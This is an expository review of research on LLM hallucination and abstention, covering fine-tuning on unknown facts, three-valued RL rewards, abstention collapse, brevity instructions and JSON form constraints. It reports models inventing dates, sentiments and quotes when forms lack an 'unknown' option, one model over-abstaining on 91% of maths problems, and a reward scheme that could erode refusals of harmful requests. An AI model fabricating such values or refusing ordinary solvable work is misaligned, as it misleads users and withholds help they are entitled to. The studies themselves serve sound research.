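A true answer can be a bad training example. If the model never learned the fact in pretraining, fine-tuning trains it to state something for which it had no basis, and it may then do the same on other questions. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this long-standing suspicion on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They used short questions about people, places and works, such as who founded an organisation. Before fine-tuning, they had the model answer each question 170 times with varying prompts. Ten of these were its most probable answers and 160 were random samples. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

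| Category | Most probable answers | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Not needed | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Not needed | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% |

The researchers fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on new questions was lower the more of them the dataset contained. A simple formula fitted the results well:

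accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the dataset, and accuracy is in per cent. Learning an unknown example thus lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it. On types of question that the fine-tuning data did not cover, both effects had the same signs but were about half as large or less.

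Fine-tuning only on unknown facts eventually reduced accuracy even on well-known ones. The model answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the best stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Training only on HighlyKnown facts, which look like the safest examples, gave an overall accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for training only on MaybeKnown facts. MaybeKnown facts seem to help the model use knowledge that it recalls unreliably.

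*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found a different main cause from the one Gekhman and colleagues had suggested, which was that the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge. The researchers first reproduced the effect in small open models. In one with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned 8,000 new facts, but it didn't fall when the new facts were left out.

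They then taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million facts about places with city-like names reduced accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points, while training on a million about places with codes reduced it by no more than 4. With 10,000 facts, names that were part city and part code gave losses in between. A general habit of answering without basis doesn't explain these differences, because it should develop equally with either kind of name.

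Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory in which similar names have overlapping internal representations. When training moves the answer for "Bergadena" towards Greece, it also moves the answer for Milan:

shift in Milan's score for Greece = strength of the update × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

The model starts placing Milan in Greece once the shifts add up to more than Italy's original lead. Random codes barely overlap with Milan, so even a very large number of them does little damage.

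This is strong evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't rule out learned guessing. Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. That excludes questions the model could never answer, where a habit of guessing would matter most. Kang and colleagues, whose work Gekhman and colleagues cite, found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses attached to unfamiliar examples in its training data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites another effect, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

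If the developer only wants to teach a format or a style, the simplest protection is to remove unknown facts from the data or stop training early. Another is to update only the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and freeze the rest. In Kaplan and colleagues' test, a model trained this way learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93.1% of the old ones, compared with 78.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. For developers who want to add facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. The developer saves a copy of the model after one pass through the known examples, then continues training with a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the copy's. This reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, it reduced the loss of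 old facts from 7.4 points to 1.7.

### True text and familiar text

For long answers, a developer can filter individual claims instead of whole examples. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares two sources of training text, Wikipedia and the model's own writing on the same subjects, and two ways of filtering the claims in them. The external filter keeps a claim if the Wikipedia article supports it. The internal filter is a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the model's internal activity while it processes the claim. Another model then joins the remaining claims into new training texts. If none remain, the training example becomes an apology for not answering. The researchers keep the number of claims equal across the methods because shorter answers tend to contain a smaller share of errors.

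They then asked the fine-tuned models about new subjects and checked the claims against Wikipedia. These are the results for biographies by Mistral-7B, an open model:

| Training text | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Own text, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
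| Own text, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own text, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on the model's own text worked better than training on Wikipedia once the worst claims were removed, and the internal filter did better than the external one, although it let through more false claims. Combining the model's own text with the internal filter gave the best results for all three models and all three subjects in the study, though on film and book plots its lead over the external filter was sometimes negligible. Training on true text could even do harm, as when real plot summaries reduced the share of supported claims in Llama-2's summaries from 47.4% to 25.8%. The researchers suspect the real summaries contained too many facts the model didn't know, which fits Gekhman and colleagues' results.

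Multiplying the averages for Mistral gives about 18 supported and 44 unsupported claims per request for the original model, and about 6 supported and 2 unsupported for the best version. Training on randomly chosen claims gave about 5 and 4. Most of the fall in unsupported claims therefore came from writing less, and the internal filter mainly improved the remaining claims. It may have done so partly by favouring vaguer ones, since the claims that only the internal filter accepted were shorter than those that only the external filter accepted.

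The internal filter also depends on an outside source of truth, because the researchers trained the probe on claims they had checked against Wikipedia. In the biography test, they did this for only 250 people, compared with 7,207 in the fine-tuning data. The method can't teach a model anything new, so if a model knows nothing about a field, the best result is that it abstains there.

### Labelling questions as known or unknown

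To teach a model directly to abstain, developers need questions it can't answer. They usually find these by sampling many of the model's answers to each training question and comparing them with the correct one. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) samples 256 answers per question and labels the question unknown if none is correct.

An "unknown" label of this kind is fairly reliable. Gekhman and colleagues' model never got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, whatever they trained it on. A "known" label is less reliable, because a single lucky guess is enough. Suppose a model picks birthdays at random from 365 days. The chance that at least one of 256 guesses is right is 1 − (364/365)^256, or about 50%, so the rule would label about half of these birthdays as known. Real models tend to repeat a few answers, which makes lucky guesses rarer. But almost every question with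 only two or three plausible answers would count as known. Requiring a minimum share of correct samples avoids this. Requiring half in effect sets the same confidence threshold as a penalty of one point per error.

The simplest way to use the labels is to replace the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" and fine-tune as usual. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with a dataset in which half the questions were unknown to the model. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of them. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% and wrong answers from 57% to about 22%, so the model lost roughly one correct answer for every five wrong ones it avoided. The replacement answers also prevented the decline in accuracy from long training, since the model no longer had unknown facts to learn.

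A related method, R-Tuning, has at least two forms. Wei and colleagues use the name for relabelling with "I don't know". *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes a form in which every training response gives the correct answer and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the model had answered correctly. Because this second form keeps the unknown facts in the training data, it carries the risk that Gekhman and colleagues found.

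Fixed labels can also teach a model to abstain too broadly. After Wei and colleagues trained a model on relabelled factual questions, it abstained on 91.3% of a set of school maths problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before the training. The model had apparently learned that "I don't know" was a common response without learning when it was appropriate.

### What a guess earns

Reinforcement learning awards points for a model's answers instead of training it to reproduce fixed ones. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so training favours guessing. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so training favours abstaining. The calculation is the same when a question states the penalty, but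 here training uses the points to update the model's parameters.

A three-valued, or ternary, reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. As *TIAR* (2026) points out, this always sets the break-even point at a 50% chance of being right. A model that followed it perfectly would still answer questions on which it had a 60% chance, and get four in ten of those wrong.

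Many developers use GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to the same question and compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable. Wei and colleagues give the example of a group with one abstention and one wrong answer. If both earn −1, neither is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. With a three-valued reward they earn 0 and −1, so the abstention becomes more probable. If the group also contains several correct answers, the average rises above zero and the abstention becomes less probable. The same reward can therefore encourage abstention on hard questions and discourage it on easy ones, without anyone labeling the questions by difficulty.

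### How ordinary reinforcement learning reduces abstention

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of rewarding only correct answers. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, then tested them on unanswerable questions. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply on 30% of one set of unanswerable maths problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also abstained less after training, and most ended close to zero.

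The researchers then had another model, o3-mini, make some of the training problems unanswerable, and rewarded the model being trained for answering "I don't know" to these. In one problem, someone erases one of several consecutive whole numbers, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The problem omits the fact that the numbers start at 1, so the erased number can't be determined. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while one trained with unanswerable problems replied "I don't know".

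When unanswerable maths problems made up 10% of the training data, three of the four models abstained on 79% to 85% of such problems. The fourth, a small model specialised in maths, abstained on only 4%. Accuracy on answerable problems usually fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, but by up to 10 on one set from a harder competition. When half of the training data was unanswerable, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for one model and from 36% to 25% for another.

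Shi and colleagues also report that the training carried over to factual questions, where one model abstained on 99% of the unanswerable ones. But all the answerable test questions were about maths, so the model might have declined most answerable factual questions too. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the training data by hand and found that about 13% of the problems o3-mini had altered were not proper unanswerable problems. If any of these could still be solved, the reward taught the models to abstain on them too.

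*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a wider range of questions that call for abstention, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Two models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on. Both had learned mainly by imitating other models' reasoning, so this isn't direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 provided a better test because its developers published the model after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the first two stages, which used example responses and then comparisons between better and worse responses. It got worse in the last stage, which used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

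The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models have internal signals of whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain. The models seem to have some of the knowledge they need to abstain, but don't use it in their final answers. Prompting them to abstain in such cases helped, without making them decline many more answerable questions. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models differ greatly in how often they guess instead of abstaining, which suggests that newer training can lead to very different results.

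### Restoring abstention with a three-valued reward

Wei and colleagues compared several kinds of training on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained on one set of factual questions and tested on four. Their hallucination rate is the percentage of all questions answered wrongly, so the next table labels it "wrong". The figures are averages for questions answered from memory, and the remainder are abstentions.

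| Training | Llama: correct | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
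| Three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

With the two-valued reward, both models gave more correct answers than before training but almost stopped abstaining. The three-valued reward eliminated most of the wrong answers, and Llama's accuracy was only 1.1 points lower than before training. The two-valued reward is a fairer baseline, since a developer could have used the same computation for that. Compared with it, the three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 5.7 points for Llama and 10 for Qwen, and reduced wrong answers by 43 and 58 points. Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels reduced correct answers far more. The model trained with the three-valued reward solved 84.6% of the school maths problems, slightly more than before training.

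Adding known and unknown labels to the three-valued reward made the results slightly worse. Wei and colleagues think the labels went out of date during training because they were based on what the model knew beforehand. Reinforcement learning with fresh samples measures what the model knows again at every step.

Changing the reward for an abstention moves the break-even point. If abstaining earns r points, answering is better only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values with Llama, this time giving it retrieved documents to consult:

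| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Going from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven wrong answers for every correct one, but going from 0 to 0.5 removed more correct answers than wrong ones. The second increase makes sense only if a wrong answer does considerably more harm than a missing one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce wrong answers without severe losses, particularly in larger models.

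### When a penalty makes a model stop answering

*KARL* (2026) describes runs in which the same kind of reward, with three fixed values, made the model abstain too much early in training. On hard questions, most groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and training on these groups makes abstaining more likely. Once every response in a group is an abstention, the rewards are all equal, so learning stops.

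Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain why the model may then fail to recover. Let P be the probability that it answers a question. The effect of the reward on the decision to answer is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% but only about 0.01 when P is 1%. Developers normally add a penalty that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues show that this pull contains the same factor, so it also fades when the model rarely answers, which is when it is needed. The average reward still rises from a negative number towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

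In their analysis, the collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average, many questions share the same limited confidence signal, and the model chooses during training whether to abstain. Ordinary language models don't fit all the assumptions of the proof, so the researchers also ran experiments. Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions that it could still solve. Wei and colleagues' models kept answering, so a collapse is not inevitable, but a developer should track the number of correct answers as well as the average reward.

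GRPO can also cancel out a large penalty when answers have become rare. In a group of eight responses with seven abstentions and one wrong answer penalized L points, the average is −L/8 and the standard deviation is L√7/8. The wrong answer's adjusted score is therefore −√7, or about −2.65, whatever L is. A penalty of 9, meant to make the model answer only when it is 90% sure, then has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

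*TIAR* proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on how often the model's attempts at the same question succeed. The reward is 1 if all attempts fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. The break-even point stays at 50%, but the difference in reward between answering and abstaining grows on very easy and very hard questions. This larger difference should give a clearer signal, though it doesn't help a developer who needs a stricter threshold.

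Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. Their model always answers and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. It receives a reward of 1 − (Y − c)² for the report, where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. If the model is right 70% of the time, its average reward is highest at c = 0.7, so overstating or understating its confidence lowers the reward. After training, software withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. In their experiments, this method increased the number of questions answered while also improving accuracy and calibration. It also lets a developer use different thresholds for different products without retraining. But the reported confidence may need recalibrating for new kinds of question, as Moon's tests of external thresholds showed.

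### Learning falsehoods from rewarded reasoning

None of these rewards checks the reasoning that leads to an answer. A model may write in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and finish with a correct answer. The reward then makes the whole response more probable, including the false sentence. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, November 2026) tested whether models learn falsehoods this way.

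Researchers trained six open models with GRPO on two sets of factual questions, rewarding only the final answer. A separate language model extracted false claims from the reasoning of rewarded responses and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false claim as one of four options. The researchers compared how often the model being trained chose the false claim just before the rewarded update and at later points in training. This rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false claims about questions outside the training data, which earned no reward.

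The increase was almost the same for false claims the model had retracted as for those it had let stand. It was larger on harder questions, probably because of how GRPO adjusts scores. If only one response out of eight is correct, its adjusted score is √7, or about 2.65, but if seven are correct, each gets only 0.38. GRPO therefore reinforces a false claim much more strongly when it appears in the only correct response to a hard question.

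Atmakuru and Goyal also replaced one option with "None of the above". After training had rewarded a falsehood, the models chose this option 7.23 points less often on average. The learned falsehoods persisted through a second pass of training, and a penalty for departing from the original model reduced the effect only slightly. The models had many falsehoods to learn from, since between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false claim.

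The multiple-choice rates don't show how often the models would state these falsehoods in normal use. But the models also assigned a higher probability to the false claims when given only the question, which suggests the effect isn't limited to the test format. Scoring every sentence of the reasoning might prevent the effect, but it would take a lot of work and could make a model less likely to consider and reject wrong ideas. For simple factual questions, where long reasoning helps less than in maths, rewarding shorter reasoning may be a solution that takes less work, though Atmakuru and Goyal did not test this.

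### Abstentions and safety refusals

Saying "I don't know" and refusing a dangerous request both withhold an answer, so training a model for one can affect the other. In some of the training data for *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, the response for a subject with no acceptable claims was "I'm sorry, I'm unable to fulfill your request." This sounds like a refusal, although the problem was a lack of knowledge. Training on this response could make a model more likely to refuse harmless requests, and it makes the two behaviours harder to count separately.

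A reward for truthful answers can also weaken refusals of harmful requests. Under the three-valued scheme, a model that knows how to make a poison earns one point for explaining it correctly and zero for declining. If the training data includes such questions without a separate scoring rule, the reward favours answering them. Even if the data excludes them, training a model to answer whenever it knows the answer might lead it to answer questions it should refuse.

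The main experiments on abstention leave the size of these effects unclear. Kirichenko and colleagues deliberately focused on questions that nobody could answer definitively, rather than on refusals based on policy or safety. Wei and colleagues and Shi and colleagues tested factual and mathematical questions. A developer can reduce the risk by giving forbidden requests their own reward, with a point for refusing and a penalty for complying, and by using different wording for ignorance and refusal. Tests before and after training should include dangerous requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and factual questions that the original model could and couldn't answer.

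## Rules about format, length and sources

A developer who can't retrain a model can still control how it answers by telling it to be brief, making it fill in a form or letting it use only certain sources. These rules can cause hallucinations, even though they don't forbid any subject and many have nothing to do with truth. Sometimes the truthful response is a correction or an admission of ignorance, and a rule may leave no room for either.

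### Instructions to be brief

Many services tell their models to keep answers short, which saves time and money. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Giskard, measured how this instruction affects false answers. It tested 17 models on 876 questions based on satirical or misleading content in English, French and Spanish. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won the elections. The plan came from a satirical story, but one answer named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the French and Italian governments.

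About half of the questions had no instructions or neutral ones, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user". The rest came with a request to answer concisely, briefly or in a few words. Asking for brevity significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B were among the 11, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant effect. The graders checked only whether a model presented the satirical story as true. For some questions, any other answer passed, even a wrong one, so the result applies to false premises and not to accuracy in general.

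Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, attributes the effect to a lack of space, because a good rebuttal must point out the false premise, explain the error and give the correct information. Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, since "No country has announced such a plan" is as short as many false answers. A request for "a few words" may also suggest that the user expects a name. Giskard did not test either explanation.

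The size of the effect in current models is also unclear. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, reports that the newest flagship models were not significantly more factual than their predecessors from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at debunking claims that users stated outright, but no better at noticing false premises in leading questions. Berenstein doesn't report a new comparison of brief and neutral instructions.

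For questions with a valid answer, brevity may be harmless or even useful, and a shorter answer contains fewer claims that could be false. The same instruction to be brief can also affect models differently. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), it cut the median response of large models from 197 tokens to 78, a 60% reduction, but shortened small models' responses by only 15%. Developers should therefore test the exact wording on the model that will use it.

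A safer rule limits ordinary answers but exempts corrections: "Answer in at most two sentences. If the question assumes something false or doubtful, say so first, even if this takes longer." Giskard did not test an exemption like this, so a developer would need to try it on questions with true and false premises.

### Instructions to admit uncertainty

Telling a model to say when it lacks information can greatly reduce fabrication. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave models social media posts with the number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply, and asked how people had reacted. Any description of their opinions was therefore invented. In an early version of the task, models that answered in prose fabricated a reaction 39% of the time. Telling them not to infer sentiment, and to say when there was no reaction data, reduced this to 4%.

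Models differ greatly in how much they need such an instruction. In the main experiment, which had no such instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 never fabricated a reaction in prose and GPT-5.5 did so once in 40 trials. Nine open models with 0.8 to 26 billion parameters did so in 65% to 100% of trials. But size and capability do not reliably predict fabrication, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 fabricated in 98% of trials and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 55%.

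Instructions that refer to the model's own confidence seem less dependable. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to choose one of four answers only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, and otherwise to ask for help by replying "5". The wording used for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which asked for help on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that, so the researchers had to rewrite the prompt. In Moon's tests of small models, the wording of a prompt likewise affected abstention far more than the threshold in it.

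The instruction in Usman's test named the evidence that had to be present, so a model could check its input for it, whereas a confidence threshold requires the model to judge its own knowledge. The experiments are too different for a direct comparison, but they favour specific instructions, such as "If the ticket doesn't include the customer's words, write 'The ticket does not say'". Where the answer has to come from memory, training the model to abstain probably works better than an instruction alone.

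### How software enforces a format

If another program has to read a model's output, the developer usually needs a fixed format such as JSON, which stores information in named fields. Asking for the format in the prompt doesn't guarantee it, but constrained generation does. At each step, software determines which tokens the format allows, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. For each possible next token s, the new probability is

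P_C(s) = P(s)/Z if the format allows s, and 0 if it doesn't

where P(s) is the model's original probability and Z is the total original probability of all the allowed tokens.

Suppose a company uses a model to enter invoices in a database. The form requires a payment date, which one invoice lacks. The table shows how likely the model is to start its entry in different ways. In JSON, "null" marks a missing value.

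| Start of the entry | No constraint | Form accepts only a date | Form accepts a date or null |
|---|---|---|---|
| null | 85% | 0% | 85% |
| 2023 | 9% | 60% | 9% |
| 2024 | 4.5% | 30% | 4.5% |
| 2025 | 1.5% | 10% | 1.5% |

When the form accepts only a date, Z is 0.15, so the software divides the probability of each year by 0.15. The chance of an invented date rises from 15% to 100%. The probability of the most likely guess rises from 9% to 60%, so a developer who treats the rescaled probabilities as confidence scores would trust that guess far too much.

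The developer can fix the form by keeping the field but letting it contain null. In the JSON schema, the file that defines the form, the developer changes the field's type from "string" to ["string", "null"]. The output is still valid JSON, and the company can send invoices with a null date to an employee.

The repair works only if the model gives null a reasonable probability. Suppose the model has an 84% probability of starting a sentence such as "The invoice gives no date" and a 1% probability of writing null. When the software blocks the sentence, the probability of null rises only to 1/16, or about 6%. The prompt should therefore explain that null is the correct entry for a missing value.

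Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that constrained generation can't lower accuracy if the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same and the constraint allows the correct answer. The constraint changes the probability of the correct answer from P to P/Z\*, where Z\* is the product of Z over the answer's tokens. Z\* is at most 1, so the probability never falls. In the invoice example, the form that accepts only a date doesn't meet the last condition, because the correct entry is null.

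The theorem also covers only accuracy, so false answers can become more common even when its conditions hold. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, answers wrongly 30% and abstains 50%. If a form rules out abstentions and the ratio of right to wrong answers stays the same, the model is right 40% of the time and wrong 60%. Accuracy doubles, but the net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) falls from −10 to −20.

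### Forms without an "unknown" option

Usman tested what happens when the models have to enter the missing reactions in a form. It asked for a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote. In one version, every field accepted either "insufficient evidence" or null. In another, the model had to fill in every field and had neither option. These are the shares of responses with invented reactions for some of the 13 models:

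| Model | Prose | Form with an "unknown" option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 had the same information each time, but the required fields raised its fabrication rate from 2% to 100%. All nine open models also reached 100%. Haiku's rate was zero because it broke the format in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the form. Opus did much the same in 39 of 53 trials. Such refusals keep false data out of a database, but a program that expects JSON will treat them as errors.

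The "unknown" option solved the problem for GPT-5.5 and nearly solved it for Opus. Gemma 4 26B invented a reaction in 60% of trials with the option and in 88% when answering in prose, so Usman overstates the result in writing that all nine open models ignored it. In a stricter test, where software enforced the form, the open models never used the option for the sentiment, the themes or the quote in 203 trials. These models nearly always fabricated in prose too, so a better form had few abstentions to restore.

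Usman also tested the form with the instruction that had worked so well in prose. When fields were required, the instruction made no difference to four of six models, including GPT-5.5, which still fabricated every time. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it entered null in every field. Each model had only ten trials, but the result is a good reason to repeat tests when a service changes from prose to JSON.

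Hallucination is more likely in some fields than in others. In a second experiment, Usman used 20 customer support tickets for calls without transcripts. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment every time. For instance, it chose "frustrated" when the ticket had high priority and the customer had called before. It invented complaints in three cases but never a quote, because it could write "no quote available" in that field. A model can say in a text field that it doesn't know, but it can't do so in a fixed list unless the developer included that option.

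None of the three Claude models invented anything about the customers, although Sonnet had invented the public's reaction in 90% of the earlier trials with the same kind of form. A developer therefore can't assume that a model tested on one kind of record will behave the same way on another. Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason, instead of filling in the form. When the tickets included transcripts, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly.

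Usman recommends giving every required list an "unknown" option and measuring how often the model uses it. The test should include records with and without the information, to check that the model doesn't choose "unknown" when the answer is there.

The same problem affects models that call other software. A restaurant search, for example, may require coordinates when the user has only named a town. In one of Le Jeune and colleagues' examples, a model's coordinates for Kumbo in Cameroon were about 260 kilometres off. Leaving out a required value lowered accuracy more than any other change they made to users' requests, because the models tended to invent it. The developer should let the model ask the user for the missing value before making the call. Berenstein found little progress on such tasks in newer models, except in Google's Gemini family.

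### Does a structured format lower accuracy?

Researchers have also disputed whether formats make models worse at questions that do have answers. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict formats could harm reasoning but help with classification, where a limited list of answers prevents some errors. The company dottxt, which makes software for constrained generation, replied that the study had compared constrained and unconstrained models unfairly.

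Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from that of enforcing it. They tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic problems, using JSON and three other formats. In the six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models lost little or nothing from the request, but enforcement could still lower accuracy sharply. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59.4 points in mathematics with enforced XML, although it gained 2.2 with enforced JSON. The open models recovered most of their lost accuracy when they answered freely first and then converted the answer to the required format.

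Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with the same prompt and expected format, with and without enforcing that format. Results were as good or better with enforcement. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from also restricting the answer's content, for example by requiring a whole number between 0 and 999 for competition mathematics. Their scoring counts a correct answer as wrong if a program can't extract it, so part of the benefit comes from making answers easier for the program to extract.

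*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports contrary results. Asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The result for gpt-oss-20b was noisy. An early score for Qwen was implausibly low because its reasoning had been cut short. A developer who sees a sudden drop after adding a format should check for truncated reasoning first.

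Studies conflict on whether requesting a format or enforcing it does more harm, but those on both sides found large differences between models. In many cases, format has no effect. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found none in 43 of 48 scenarios. Long, complicated forms are a greater risk. *ExtractBench* (2026) repeated 210 extraction tasks with the structured output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that accuracy could fall even when the output was valid. None of the modes produced valid output for a financial form with 369 fields. A developer can test the intended model with and without enforcement, and divide a large form into smaller ones if necessary.

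Output in a valid format can still contain false values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models fill in forms from material that contained the answers. The format was almost always correct, but the best models got 83.0% of the values right from ordinary text and 23.7% from meeting transcripts. In one case, the text described someone as a "country music artist" and the output said "American country music artist". The scoring required exact matches and would reject "United States" where the reference answer was "American", so the remaining 17% for ordinary text is not a hallucination rate.

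Small models may be more prone to such errors. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, producing the format can take up much of the capacity needed for reasoning. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) finds that enforcing the format fixes the output's structure but leaves errors of meaning that depend on model size. With a model of any size, the developer still has to check the values against the source.

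### Answering only from supplied sources

Developers often give a model documents and tell it to answer only from them. The model then doesn't have to rely on its memory, but the documents may not contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) labels each set of documents by whether it is sufficient to infer the answer. A language model then grades each response as correct, abstaining or hallucinated.

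Using both labels helps a developer find the cause of an error. If the documents are sufficient and the answer is wrong, the model has misread or ignored them. If they are insufficient and the model answers anyway, it has guessed or used its memory. Even a correct answer then breaks the rule, but a test that scores only correctness would count it as a success. One of the study's published prompts swaps the definitions of the two labels, so it needs correcting before reuse.

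The information can also go missing while the model is working. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), researchers told models to base their answers on the value a software tool returned, then made the tool fail in one of eight ways, such as by returning no data. After three turns, the models could no longer call the tool and had to respond. They sometimes asserted values the tool had not returned. The rule should therefore include an instruction for failures, such as "If the tool returns no value, report that the lookup failed."

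Restricting the type of source can cause false statements too. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) asked models for computer science papers but allowed only journal articles, although many of the field's important papers appear at conferences. Models without step-by-step reasoning broke the rule in 66% to 75% of cases, mostly by naming real conference papers. Reasoning models broke it in 13% to 26% of cases, but in 11% to 13% they altered facts to fit it, for example by presenting a conference paper as a journal article. They also invented papers in 11% to 12% of cases, compared with 6% to 9% for the other models.

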